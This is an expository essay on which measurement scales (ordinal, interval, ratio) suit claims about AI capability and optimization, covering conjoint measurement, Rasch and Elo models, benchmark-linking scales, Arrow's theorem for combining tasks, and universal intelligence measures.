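Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived an interval scale from choices between gambles. Success rates on tasks can also yield one, even though we can't lay systems end to end as we do rods to measure length.

The method is *additive conjoint measurement*, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It applies to things with two components. One of Narens and Luce's examples is food that an animal gets after a delay, where the components are the amount of food and the length of the delay. Suppose the animal is indifferent between 10 grams after one minute and 20 grams after three minutes. The extra 10 grams exactly make up for the extra two minutes, so we have matched a step in one component with a step in the other without adding anything. With AI, the two components are the system and the task, and we observe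 which system-task pairs have higher success rates.

Narens and Luce list conditions that together guarantee a scale. For systems and tasks they are:

1. Order: we can rank all pairs by success rate, with ties allowed.
2. Independence: if one system does at least as well as another on one task, it does so on every task. Likewise, if one task is at least as easy as another for one system, it is for every system.
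3. The Thomsen condition: if system *a* does as well on task *r* as *c* does on *q*, and *c* does as well on *p* as *b* does on *r*, then *a* does as well on *p* as *b* does on *q*.
4. Solvability: for any result on one task, some possible system would get the same result on any other task. For any result by one system, some possible task would give any other system the same result.
5. The Archimedean condition: enough equal steps in ability, however small, will pass any system.

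If these hold, we can give every system an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ so that one system-task pair has a higher success rate than another exactly when its θ − δ is larger. The only changes we can then make are to add a constant to all the abilities, add another to all the difficulties, and multiply both by the same positive number, so ability is on an interval scale.

### A table of success rates

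The table below starts from known abilities and difficulties, in brackets, and calculates each success rate as 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

| | Easy (0) | Medium (1) | Hard (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (0) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| System B (1) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| System C (2) | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Now suppose we see only the percentages. B does as well on the medium task as A does on the easy one, so the step in ability from A to B offsets the step in difficulty from easy to medium. C does as well on the medium task as B does on the easy one, so the step from B to C offsets the same step in difficulty. The two steps in ability are therefore equal. The step from easy to medium gives us a common unit for measuring both, which we lacked when we tried to compare gains at different points in a ranking.

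The Thomsen condition holds too. C on medium matches B on easy (73%), and B on hard matches A on medium (27%), so C on hard should match A on easy, and both are 50%. Now raise C's rate on the hard task to 60%. Independence still holds, because C still beats B and B still beats A on every task, and every system still finds the tasks harder from left to right. But the two matches require

θ_C − δ_medium = θ_B − δ_easy and θ_B − δ_hard = θ_A − δ_medium.

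Adding these equations and cancelling gives θ_C − δ_hard = θ_A − δ_easy, so the two success rates must be equal, but they are 60% and 50%. Using a different formula for the success rate wouldn't help if it still depended only on θ − δ, since equal differences would still give equal rates.

Independence is easier to violate. If we instead lower B's rate on the hard task from 27% to 10%, B beats A on two tasks but loses on the third, so no single ability can represent either system.

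Norman Campbell had demanded an operation that behaves like addition. David Krantz in 1964 and Eric Holman in 1971 showed how to construct one from the matches. To add the gap between A and B to C, we find the step in difficulty that offsets that gap, which here is the step from easy to medium. We then look for a system that does as well on the medium task as C does on the easy one. That system has an ability of 3. The Thomsen condition guarantees that grouping doesn't matter in this addition, so the proof for lengths also works here. Narens and Luce report that experimenters used such constructions in the early 1970s to measure loudness, the sensation the British committee had disagreed about.

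Exact ties are rare in real results, and a success rate of 73% measured over 100 attempts has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. A short list of systems and tasks may also violate solvability. With two systems and two tasks, we might learn only that the gap between the systems is larger than the gap between the tasks, not whether it is 1.1 or 100 times as large. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* began the study of when finite sets determine the numbers as tightly as the theorem for richer structures does.

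### Rasch, Bradley–Terry and Elo

Test designers usually assume a response curve instead of checking these conditions. The *Rasch model*, from educational testing, uses the curve in the table. Equivalently,

log(chance of success / chance of failure) = θ − δ.

The model assumes that each test-taker has one ability, that each question has one difficulty, and that every question has a logistic curve of the same steepness. An extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.72. If we keep this formula, the unit is fixed, and we can only add the same constant to every ability and difficulty.

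Other models in the same family, *item response theory*, let steepness vary between questions. They fit better but can violate independence. Suppose two questions have the same difficulty, but one has a curve three times as steep. A system one unit below that difficulty correctly answers the question with the shallower curve 27% of the time and the other 5% of the time. For a system one unit above it, the rates are 73% and 95%. Which question is easier depends on the system, so additive conjoint measurement doesn't apply directly to these success rates.

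The *Bradley–Terry model* replaces tasks with opponents and sets the log-odds that one player beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. Chess's *Elo ratings* commonly use the same curve with a different unit, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 200 means winning about 76% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no predictions, so a player rated 2,400 isn't twice as strong as one rated 1,200.

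Bradley–Terry also assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Bradley–Terry ratings therefore can't represent players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) mentions leaderboards such as LMArena that compute Elo scores for language models from people's votes, so those scores describe which answers voters prefer.

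### Does a good fit show an interval scale?

Suppose the Rasch model fits perfectly. Replace every ability θ by e^θ and every difficulty δ by e^δ. If we call the new numbers *t* and *d*, the formula becomes

chance of success = *t*/(*t* + *d*).

The abilities of A, B and C change from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The gap between B and C is now 2.72 times the gap between A and B, but every prediction stays the same. Any other increasing transformation of ability also leaves the predictions unchanged if we rewrite the response curve to match. So we can't determine which spacing is right from a good fit alone.

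*Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter on psychometrics, describes a dispute over how to measure psychological attributes. Joel Michell and Andrew Kyngdon doubt that standard psychometric practice shows that these attributes are quantities. On their view, additive conjoint measurement is a better foundation because it tests for the required structure. Denny Borsboom and his co-authors reply that item response theory already offers useful measurement tools. Klaas Sijtsma notes that taking the critics seriously could slow psychological research considerably, and the chapter raises the question of whether that would be so bad.

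The critics are right that a good fit is a weak test. A Rasch model can come within five percentage points of every cell in the altered table (the one with 60% in the corner), even though the table's exact rates violate the Thomsen condition. With 100 attempts per cell, gaps that small are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

The scale has empirical content even though we can relabel it. We have the same freedom with length, where we can represent joining rods by multiplication instead of addition. Once we require success to depend on ability *minus* difficulty, a rich enough set of exact comparisons fixes the spacing, even if we don't assume a logistic curve. Requiring subtraction is a convention, but whether any numbers can meet that requirement depends on the results, and none can for the altered table.

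Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants AI researchers to state such choices openly. For every claim, they would specify the set of things measured, the numerical structure, the rule that assigns the numbers, and the transformations that preserve the meaning. Perrier classifies leaderboard ranks as ordinal, and training time, energy use and parameter counts as ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory.

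The programme combines the representational theory of measurement, probability theory, metrology (the science of units and calibration) and psychometrics. It would use different methods for different layers of an AI system, from the power consumption of chips to the behaviour of groups of agents. Perrier suggests conjoint measurement for trade-offs such as performance against efficiency, but doesn't carry one out. Perrier also lists obstacles, such as systems that change during measurement and systems that excel at some tasks but lag at others. A single scale of capability may not exist for systems with such uneven abilities.

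### Many benchmarks, one scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so the method links benchmarks through the models they share. It leaves out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's steepness, and σ is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

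The predicted scores stay the same if we add a constant to every *C* and *D*, or if we double them all and halve every α. These are the permissible transformations of an interval scale. To choose one set of numbers, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. Within this model, it is meaningful to say that o1-mini lies about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4, because the ratio depends on where we put the zero. If we moved the zero up to Claude 2.0, which scores 1.40, the ratio would be 6.25.

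The spacing depends on the logistic curve, and the data don't show that this curve is the right one. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, with the same number of parameters. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but on the logistic curve it takes twice the increase.

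A comparison with the *time horizon* gives some outside support for the logistic spacing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models they had data for, and kept the rest for testing. The line explained 85% of the variation, and one unit of capability corresponds to tasks about 40 times as long. This is better evidence than the fit to the benchmarks alone, but it relies on treating equal *multiples* of task length as equal steps.

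Independence is harder to defend. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, but defend theirs as a simple approximation that predicts most benchmark scores well. Very hard and very easy tests cause another problem. GPT-2 is more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. If we take that tie literally, independence fails even though neither model specializes.

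### Difficulty that people describe in advance

In Ho and colleagues' method, a benchmark's difficulty depends on which models have taken it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted scales that don't depend on which models are tested. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they described 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, mind modelling and several areas of knowledge. Each kind of demand has levels from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with three example questions per level. A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales.

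The researchers then plotted how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand and derived each model's abilities from the curves. In their example, a system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4. They found that model size mostly determined abilities involving knowledge, while chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through steps before answering, improved quantitative and logical reasoning.

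This example requires only that each scale be ordered. If we relabelled levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and changed the abilities to match, the prediction would be the same. The descriptions give level 0 a definite meaning, but they don't establish that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from level 3 to level 4.

If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are, Zhou and colleagues rate its demand for quantitative reasoning the same as for one addition. They record the extra length on a separate scale called volume. The ranking measure, by contrast, would give ten independent successes ten times as many bits of optimization as one.

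### Difficulty in bits

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) derives difficulty from the task itself and measures it in bits. Each question gives the beginning of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the test-taker must supply the next five terms. The rule in this example is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

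The *reference machine* is a small language model. Each hint has a size in bits, which is larger the less likely the machine would be to write the hint after seeing the sequence. The difficulty of a question is the size of the smallest hint that lets the machine continue the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens it takes to do so. If the machine needs no hint, only the running time counts. Each extra bit doubles the work for a search that tries hints roughly in order of size. Finding the smallest hint is intractable in general, so the test uses the smallest one that another language model can find.

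Twelve language models took the test. Each model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success curve falls to 50%. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 questions passed all the checks, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. With the weaker Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, 32 questions passed, and with Phi-4-reasoning, which is similar in size to Qwen3-14B, 38 passed.

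If the measure is a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only change the unit, as converting kelvins to degrees Rankine does, since both start at absolute zero. Abilities under one machine should be proportional to abilities under another. Hernández-Orallo compared the three machines in pairs and found correlations of at least 0.985. The fitted lines had intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, and all three uncertainty ranges included zero. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, and about the same under Phi-4-reasoning.

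The paper calls this "just an empirical check" on the possibility of a ratio scale and says it wasn't one of the research questions. The curve fits include artificial data points that put success at 100% when difficulty is zero, which may make the zeros agree better than the answers alone would. The ability estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest test-taker, is also an extrapolation, because its fitted curve reaches 50% success at roughly 240 bits and Qwen3-8B certified no question above 190.

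A ratio scale also needs more than proportionality. If we squared every ability, the numbers under the two Qwen machines would still be proportional, with a factor of 2.13 instead of 1.46, but a system that had been rated twice as able as another would now be rated four times as able. The check therefore supports a common zero but doesn't determine the spacing. We prefer bits to their squares because each bit doubles the search.

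### What would make these measures of optimization

All these scales measure capability on tasks. To treat them as measures of optimization, we have to assume that the system was trying to get a high score, so that the test's scoring rule matches the system's ranking of outcomes. That assumption can easily be false. Hernández-Orallo counts refusals and cut-off answers as failures, but notes that in both cases the model might have been able to solve the question.

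We also need a connection between ability and a baseline distribution. Hernández-Orallo's test comes closest to providing one, because it measures a hint by its surprisal under the reference machine. But many different hints may work, and some test-takers may not search for hints at all, so a question's difficulty isn't the improbability of answering it correctly by chance.

Best-of-*N* selection would supply the connection. Suppose every system does as well as the best of *N* draws from one baseline, with the same *N* on every task. If a single draw fails a pass-or-fail task with probability *f*, the system fails with probability *f*^*N*. Taking logarithms twice gives

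log(−log(chance of failure)) = log *N* + log(−log *f*).

The right-hand side is a number for the system plus a number for the task, so the success rates satisfy the order, independence and Thomsen conditions, with log *N* as the system's ability.

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| Best of 2 | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| Best of 4 | 94% | 75% | 50% |

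The ties fall in the same cells as in the first table, so the systems are again equally spaced, and each step is now a doubling of *N*. Under the Rasch model, these steps would wrongly appear unequal, because on the easy task the first doubling raises the log-odds by 1.10 and the second by 1.61.

The assumption that *N* is the same on every task is strong. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, training raised log *N* on an easy problem and lowered it on a hard one. These opposite changes violate independence, so neither log *N* nor any other single ability can represent both models.

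## Can one number cover different tasks and goals?

Even when no single ability fits all of a system's results, we can still combine them into an overall score. To claim that one system optimizes harder than another *in general*, we have to combine the comparisons from each task. The scale type of the task scores limits how we can combine them.

### When each task gives only a ranking

Suppose we know only how three systems rank on three tasks.

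| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | C | A | B |
| Task 3 | B | C | A |

Optimizer A can beat B on two of three tasks while B beats C on two and C beats A on two. Ranking them by majority then produces a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed for voters in 1785.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found such circles in published tests of language models (*Beyond Arrow*, 2026). They treat metrics, such as accuracy and response time, as the voters, but note that tasks can be voters too. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found similar circles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

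Averaging each model's ranks always gives a consistent order, but that order can depend on which other models are tested. In world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. The researchers then added Llama-2, which was the least accurate model and had a speed between Claude's and GPT-3.5's. Claude dropped to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth, although neither model's results had changed. Adding a model in this way reversed the order of a pair of models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

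The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule has some such fault. With tasks as voters, his theorem says that no rule for ranking three or more systems on two or more tasks can meet all of these conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings the tasks produce.
2. Social ordering: the overall ranking is transitive and covers every pair of systems.
3. Weak Pareto: a system that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
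4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each task.
5. Non-dictatorship: no single task settles the overall order of every pair that it separates.

Majority voting fails the second condition, and averaging ranks fails the fourth.

One proof uses the rankings in the table. Call a group of tasks *decisive* if one system must rank above another overall whenever it does better on every task in the group. By weak Pareto, all the tasks together are decisive. Any decisive group of two or more tasks can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the systems as task 1 does, the second part as task 2 does, and all remaining tasks as task 3 does. Both parts put A above B, so A is above B overall. If C is also above B overall, the overall ranking of B and C agrees with the second part and disagrees with every other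 task. Otherwise, A is above C overall, which agrees with the first part and disagrees with every other task. A further step shows that a group that determines the overall order of one pair in this way does so for every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive. Because the number of tasks is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive task, which is a dictator.

Gordienko and colleagues would give up universal domain, because real results don't come in every possible combination. Suppose the systems can be lined up from most verbal to most mathematical, and each task has a point on the line where systems do best, with results getting worse further from it. The tasks' rankings are then *single-peaked*, and majority voting gives a consistent overall ranking if the number of tasks is odd. In the researchers' main tests, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of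 cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% when all three metrics measured accuracy, and 81% when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. An overall ranking is therefore safest when the tasks nearly agree, but in that case it also adds the least to the results of any one task.

When majority voting produces a cycle, one proposal is to report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it. Of 80 OpenML datasets, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had one system that beat all others. A shortlist narrowed the field in 18 of the remaining 19.

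### Do scores help?

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that benchmarks usually order systems by their mean score across tasks. A mean uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, which Arrow's theorem leaves out, so it may seem to avoid the theorem's impossibility result.

A single number that combines scores across tasks escapes Arrow's theorem only if gaps on different tasks are comparable. Suppose each task has an interval scale with its own zero and unit. If A scores 60 on a task and B scores 50, we can rescale those scores to 1 and 0, or to a million and 0. From two scores on such a task, we can tell only which system is ahead, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

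Giving each task its own ordinal scale is at least as restrictive. In *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, Marichal and Mesiar describe every rule whose comparisons stay the same under any increasing transformation of each task's scores. A continuous rule of this kind either depends on a single task or gives every system the same score. This result applies to the ranking measure when each task has its own open baseline, because the measure's scores are then ordinal apart from their fixed zero.

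If all tasks share one ordinal scale, more rules for combining results remain valid, including the median and the worst result. But then a 3 on one task must represent the same level of achievement as a 3 on another, which requires some way of matching results across tasks.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Ratio scales allow more, even when the tasks have no common unit. Gains in expected utility over a fixed baseline are an example, because each utility function has its own unit. Suppose A scores 1 and 100 on two tasks, and B scores 10 and 20. Shrinking the first task's unit to a hundredth of its size multiplies both scores on that task by 100.

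| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original unit | 1 and 100 | 50.5 | 10 |
| B, original unit | 10 and 20 | 15 | 14.1 |
| A, new unit | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B, new unit | 1,000 and 20 | 510 | 141 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean in the original unit, but B has the higher one in the new unit. The *geometric mean*, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is 1.41 times as high for B as for A in either unit. Changing the unit multiplies the product of each system's scores by 100 and its geometric mean by 10, so the ratio between the two geometric means stays the same.

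*Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) compares the arithmetic mean of such scores to the average of a person's weight and height. One person's average may exceed another's when weight is in kilograms and height is in metres, but not in other units.

Aczél and Roberts (1989) studied which rules can merge several scores into one, given the scores' scale types and requirements such as treating all scores alike. *On the possible merging functions* shows that the arithmetic mean is the only qualifying rule in many cases, and the geometric mean in even more. Without the requirement to treat all scores alike, the rule can give them different weights. *Determining merged relative scores* contains a theorem that the ranking produced by a continuous rule stays the same when each score's unit is changed separately exactly when the rule depends only on a product of powers of the scores.

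To see why powers appear, suppose that doubling the first score exactly makes up for dividing the second by 4. Changing the units can turn any pair of positive scores into any other, so the same exchange must hold for every pair. Making the exchange twice shows that multiplying the first score by 4 makes up for dividing the second by 16. In general, multiplying the first by *r* makes up for dividing the second by *r*², so the rule must depend on the product *x*²*y*.

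The geometric mean solves the problem of units, but someone still has to choose the exponents, which determine how much each task counts. B is 10 times ahead on the first task and A is 5 times ahead on the second, so B leads if the tasks count equally. A leads if the second task's exponent is more than about 1.43 times the first's. The geometric mean also requires positive scores. A system that gains nothing on one task has a geometric mean of zero however well it does elsewhere, and a system that does worse than the baseline may have no geometric mean.

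Bits with fixed baselines have the same unit on every task, so it isn't legitimate to multiply the scores on only one task by 100. If the scores in the example are bits, both means are meaningful, but the arithmetic mean favours A and the geometric mean favours B. The scale type can therefore rule out some ways of combining scores, but it doesn't determine which of the others to use.

The table lists what each kind of scale leaves available for continuous rules.

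| Scores on the tasks | Usable comparison on one task | Rules whose order survives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinal or interval scales | which system is ahead | one task decides |
| One shared ordinal scale | the level each system reaches | median, worst or best result |
| Separate ratio scales | how many times as high one score is | products of powers, such as the geometric mean |
| Separate zeros but one shared unit | the size of the gap | weighted sums, such as the arithmetic mean |

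Best-of-*N* scores can belong in the last row, because raising one task's baseline to a power only shifts the zero of log *N* for that task.

### The dispute over search engines

Researchers in *information retrieval*, who study search engines, have argued about such averages for years. One of their measures, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Suppose that result is in position 1 for one query and position 4 for another with engine A, and in position 2 for both with engine B. A's average reciprocal rank is 0.625 and B's is 0.5, so A scores higher. But if each step down the list counts equally, B is better, because its average position is 2 and A's is 2.5.

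In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argue that most popular information retrieval measures are not interval scales, so comparing their averages is not meaningful. They replaced each measure's values with evenly spaced ones in the same order and reanalysed results from several standard test collections. The order of the averages changed noticeably. On average, 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly also changed, with some differences losing significance and others gaining it.

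Moffat (2022) replies in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that a metric's values are acceptable if something outside the metric justifies them. Academic ranks are only ordinal, but a university can average its professors' salaries because the salaries are real amounts of money. In the same way, reciprocal rank is acceptable if it reflects how useful a list of results is to its users. Spacing its values evenly would then distort a sound measurement.

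*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) argues that an interval scale has to be built from equally spaced objects, and that Moffat missed the concept of meaningfulness. Moffat has the better argument on the first point. A thermometer that showed only 0, 10 and 15 degrees would still have an interval scale. The equal spacing comes from the solvability condition, which isn't necessary for a scale to exist. On the second point, until someone shows that users find a first-place result twice as useful as a second-place one, the 25% is a fair indication of how many conclusions depend on an untested choice.

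Ferrante and colleagues also describe an earlier case, discussed by Robertson, in which the conclusion depended on the type of mean. A technique called blind feedback raised search engines' average scores when the mean was arithmetic and lowered them when it was geometric. Robertson saw no reason to call either mean more valid, since they measure different things, and suggested checking whether a conclusion holds under other transformations of the scores. The same check would suit optimization scores.

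### Universal intelligence

Instead of choosing a list of tasks, one could include them all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent acts in an environment, which returns observations and rewards. Its score is a sum over all computable environments. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the score of an agent π is

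Υ(π) = Σ *w*(ν) *V*(π, ν),

where *V*(π, ν) is the reward that the agent can expect in environment ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight *w*(ν) can be 2^(−*K*(ν)), where *K*(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description in bits. Simple environments therefore count most.

An arithmetic average needs a shared unit, which the common range from 0 to 1 supplies only by convention. The weights are harder to justify, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of *reference machine*, in effect the programming language for the descriptions. Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second, while agent B earns 1 and 0. A then scores 0.094 and B 0.125. A machine that swaps the two description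 lengths reverses the ranking, with A scoring 0.141 and B 0.031.

Changing the machine shifts complexities by only a limited number of bits, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity. Ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000, and the same change of machine can lower some environments' weights while raising others.

Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same weights as the measure. They take an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the measure gives that environment 99.9% of the weight, for example, and shrinks all the other weights by a factor of 1,000, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with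 a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like under some choice of weights.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind such weights are unnatural, and a defender of the measure can reply that nobody would choose these weights in practice. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One could require that the new machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but one would still have to choose the reference machine. An earlier attempt gave each machine a probability based on how easily other machines simulate it, but failed because no stable set of probabilities exists.

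We could try to rank one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that this never ranks any agent above another if all computable environments count. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads them to that situation and then rewards only the first agent's action, and another rewards only the second's. Putting nearly all the weight on one of those environments decides which agent scores higher. Universal intelligence can therefore rank agents only once the weights are fixed. It is then a definite number, although no algorithm can compute it exactly.

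### No free lunch

Equal weights, which might seem more neutral than weights based on simplicity, give the same average performance to all search algorithms that never check the same option twice. David Wolpert and William Macready published this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. It applies when every possible assignment of values to a finite set of options is equally likely.

Suppose three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements. Opening any two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because each unopened box still has a prize in half of the remaining arrangements.

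Under these weights, no search algorithm optimizes harder than random search. Some algorithms still do better in practice, because real problems usually have patterns to exploit, while most of the equally weighted arrangements have none. If prizes are more common in the first box, a method that opens that box first does better. Legg and Hutter's weights rank some algorithms above others by favouring simple patterns, but the reference machine determines which patterns count as simple.

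### An election with infinitely many tasks

Samuel Alexander, who works on the theory of intelligence measures, has proposed comparing two agents without giving either a number. In this proposal, environments play the part of voters, and an agent wins if it earns more reward in a decisive group of environments. The decisive groups form what mathematicians call an *ultrafilter*:

- any group that contains a decisive group is decisive;
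- the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive;
- of any group and the group of all other environments, exactly one is decisive.

These conditions rule out cycles in the ranking, because if A beats B in one decisive group and B beats C in another, then A beats C throughout the overlap of the two groups, which is also decisive. They also ensure that for any two agents, either one wins or they tie.

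With finitely many environments, every ultrafilter has a dictator, as Arrow's theorem suggests. But there are infinitely many computable environments, so decisive groups can keep shrinking without reaching a single environment. Some ultrafilters have no finite decisive group, and they satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

The proof that such ultrafilters exist doesn't construct one, and different ultrafilters can give different rankings. Suppose A does better in the even-numbered environments and B does better in the odd-numbered ones. Ultrafilters that make the even numbers decisive rank A higher, and the rest rank B higher. The comparison therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, as it does with the reference machine, and at best it gives an order.

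### Intelligence beyond the real numbers

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) replaces real numbers with *ordinals*, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω.

Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and one that prints only that program stands for 1. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program that endlessly prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore stands for ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every ordinal for which it knows a valid program. The agents are idealized reasoners that list theorems but never act on the world, so this measures knowledge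 rather than optimization.

Alexander's reason for using ordinals does apply to optimization, however. Imagine an infinite sequence of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last. If intelligence is a real-valued score and a significant improvement adds at least 1 to it, these agents must eventually overtake every other agent, because the real numbers satisfy the Archimedean condition. Alexander sees no reason why this must be true of agents. A master agent could go on designing better and better agents forever while keeping each of them less intelligent than itself. Ordinals can represent this case by giving the designed agents levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master level ω.

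A real-valued measure could still rank the agents correctly in such a case. The designed agents could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with the master at 1. But the gaps between scores would have to shrink toward zero, even if we had independent reasons to judge the improvements equal. So if the Archimedean condition fails, an ordinal scale is still possible, at least for agents that we can put in a list, but we can't have an interval or ratio scale on which equal improvements add equal amounts to the score.

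The same problem can arise when we combine tasks. Suppose we judge that no number of correct additions is worth as much as one proof of a difficult theorem. If an addition is worth 0.001 points and a proof is worth a million, then just over a billion additions outscore the proof. Any additive score that gives additions some credit has this result. The ordinal ω·*p* + *s* represents the judgement, where *p* is the number of proofs and *s* is the number of additions. But the order matters when adding ordinals, since 1 + ω equals ω while ω + 1 is larger, so an addition done before a proof would add nothing to the score, while one done after it would count.

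An ordinal scale still ranks all agents in a single order. Alexander concedes that one agent may be more intelligent in some ways and less in others, but points out that IQ tests give everyone a number anyway. In *Towards Ordinal Data Science*, Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023) instead want to extend measurement theory to orders that leave some pairs unranked. Their example is train connections between two cities, where one train may be faster and another cheaper. A traveller can discard every connection that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one, without deciding how many euros an hour is worth.

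## Which claims that one AI optimizes harder than another are meaningful?

People comparing AI systems usually say that one is ahead, that its lead is large, that its power has doubled, or that progress is speeding up. The table gives the weakest scale on which each claim is meaningful and what people making the claim must hold fixed.

| Claim | Weakest scale | What must be held fixed |
|---|---|---|
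| A optimizes harder than B | ordinal | the ranking of outcomes, and one baseline for both systems |
| A is above a limit | ordinal | the same, with the limit on the same scale as the scores |
| A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C | interval | the ranking, the baseline and the rule that spaces the scores |
| One group's average is higher than another's | interval | the same, with the same tasks for both groups |
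| Progress is accelerating | interval | the same, over the whole period |
| A optimizes twice as hard as B | ratio | all of these, plus the zero and the way of combining tasks |
| A's power has doubled | ratio | the same, at both dates |

The two sides can sometimes settle the first claim without agreeing on a baseline, because A is ahead under every baseline if its outcomes stochastically dominate B's.

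On an ordinal scale, a number alone can't define a limit. If a developer relabels scores of 10, 20 and 30 as 1, 2 and 3, a limit of 25 no longer excludes any system. The limit has to change with the scores. A reference system's score can serve as the limit, just as boiling water marks the same temperature on every thermometer.

Applying an increasing function to ordinal scores can reverse which group has the higher average, as it did earlier for the group scoring 1 and 5 and the group scoring 2 and 3. A weaker comparison that no increasing function can change is the probability that a score picked at random from the first group is higher than one picked at random from the second. In this example, that probability is one half.

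The last row is easy to get wrong because baselines change over time. Suppose a task had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting done without a system, and two years later other tools have raised that chance to 1 in 10. If the system does the task at both dates, it scores 10 bits at first and 3.3 later. Someone could report that its power fell by two thirds, although it does the same thing as before. To compare the two dates, we have to use one of the baselines for both.

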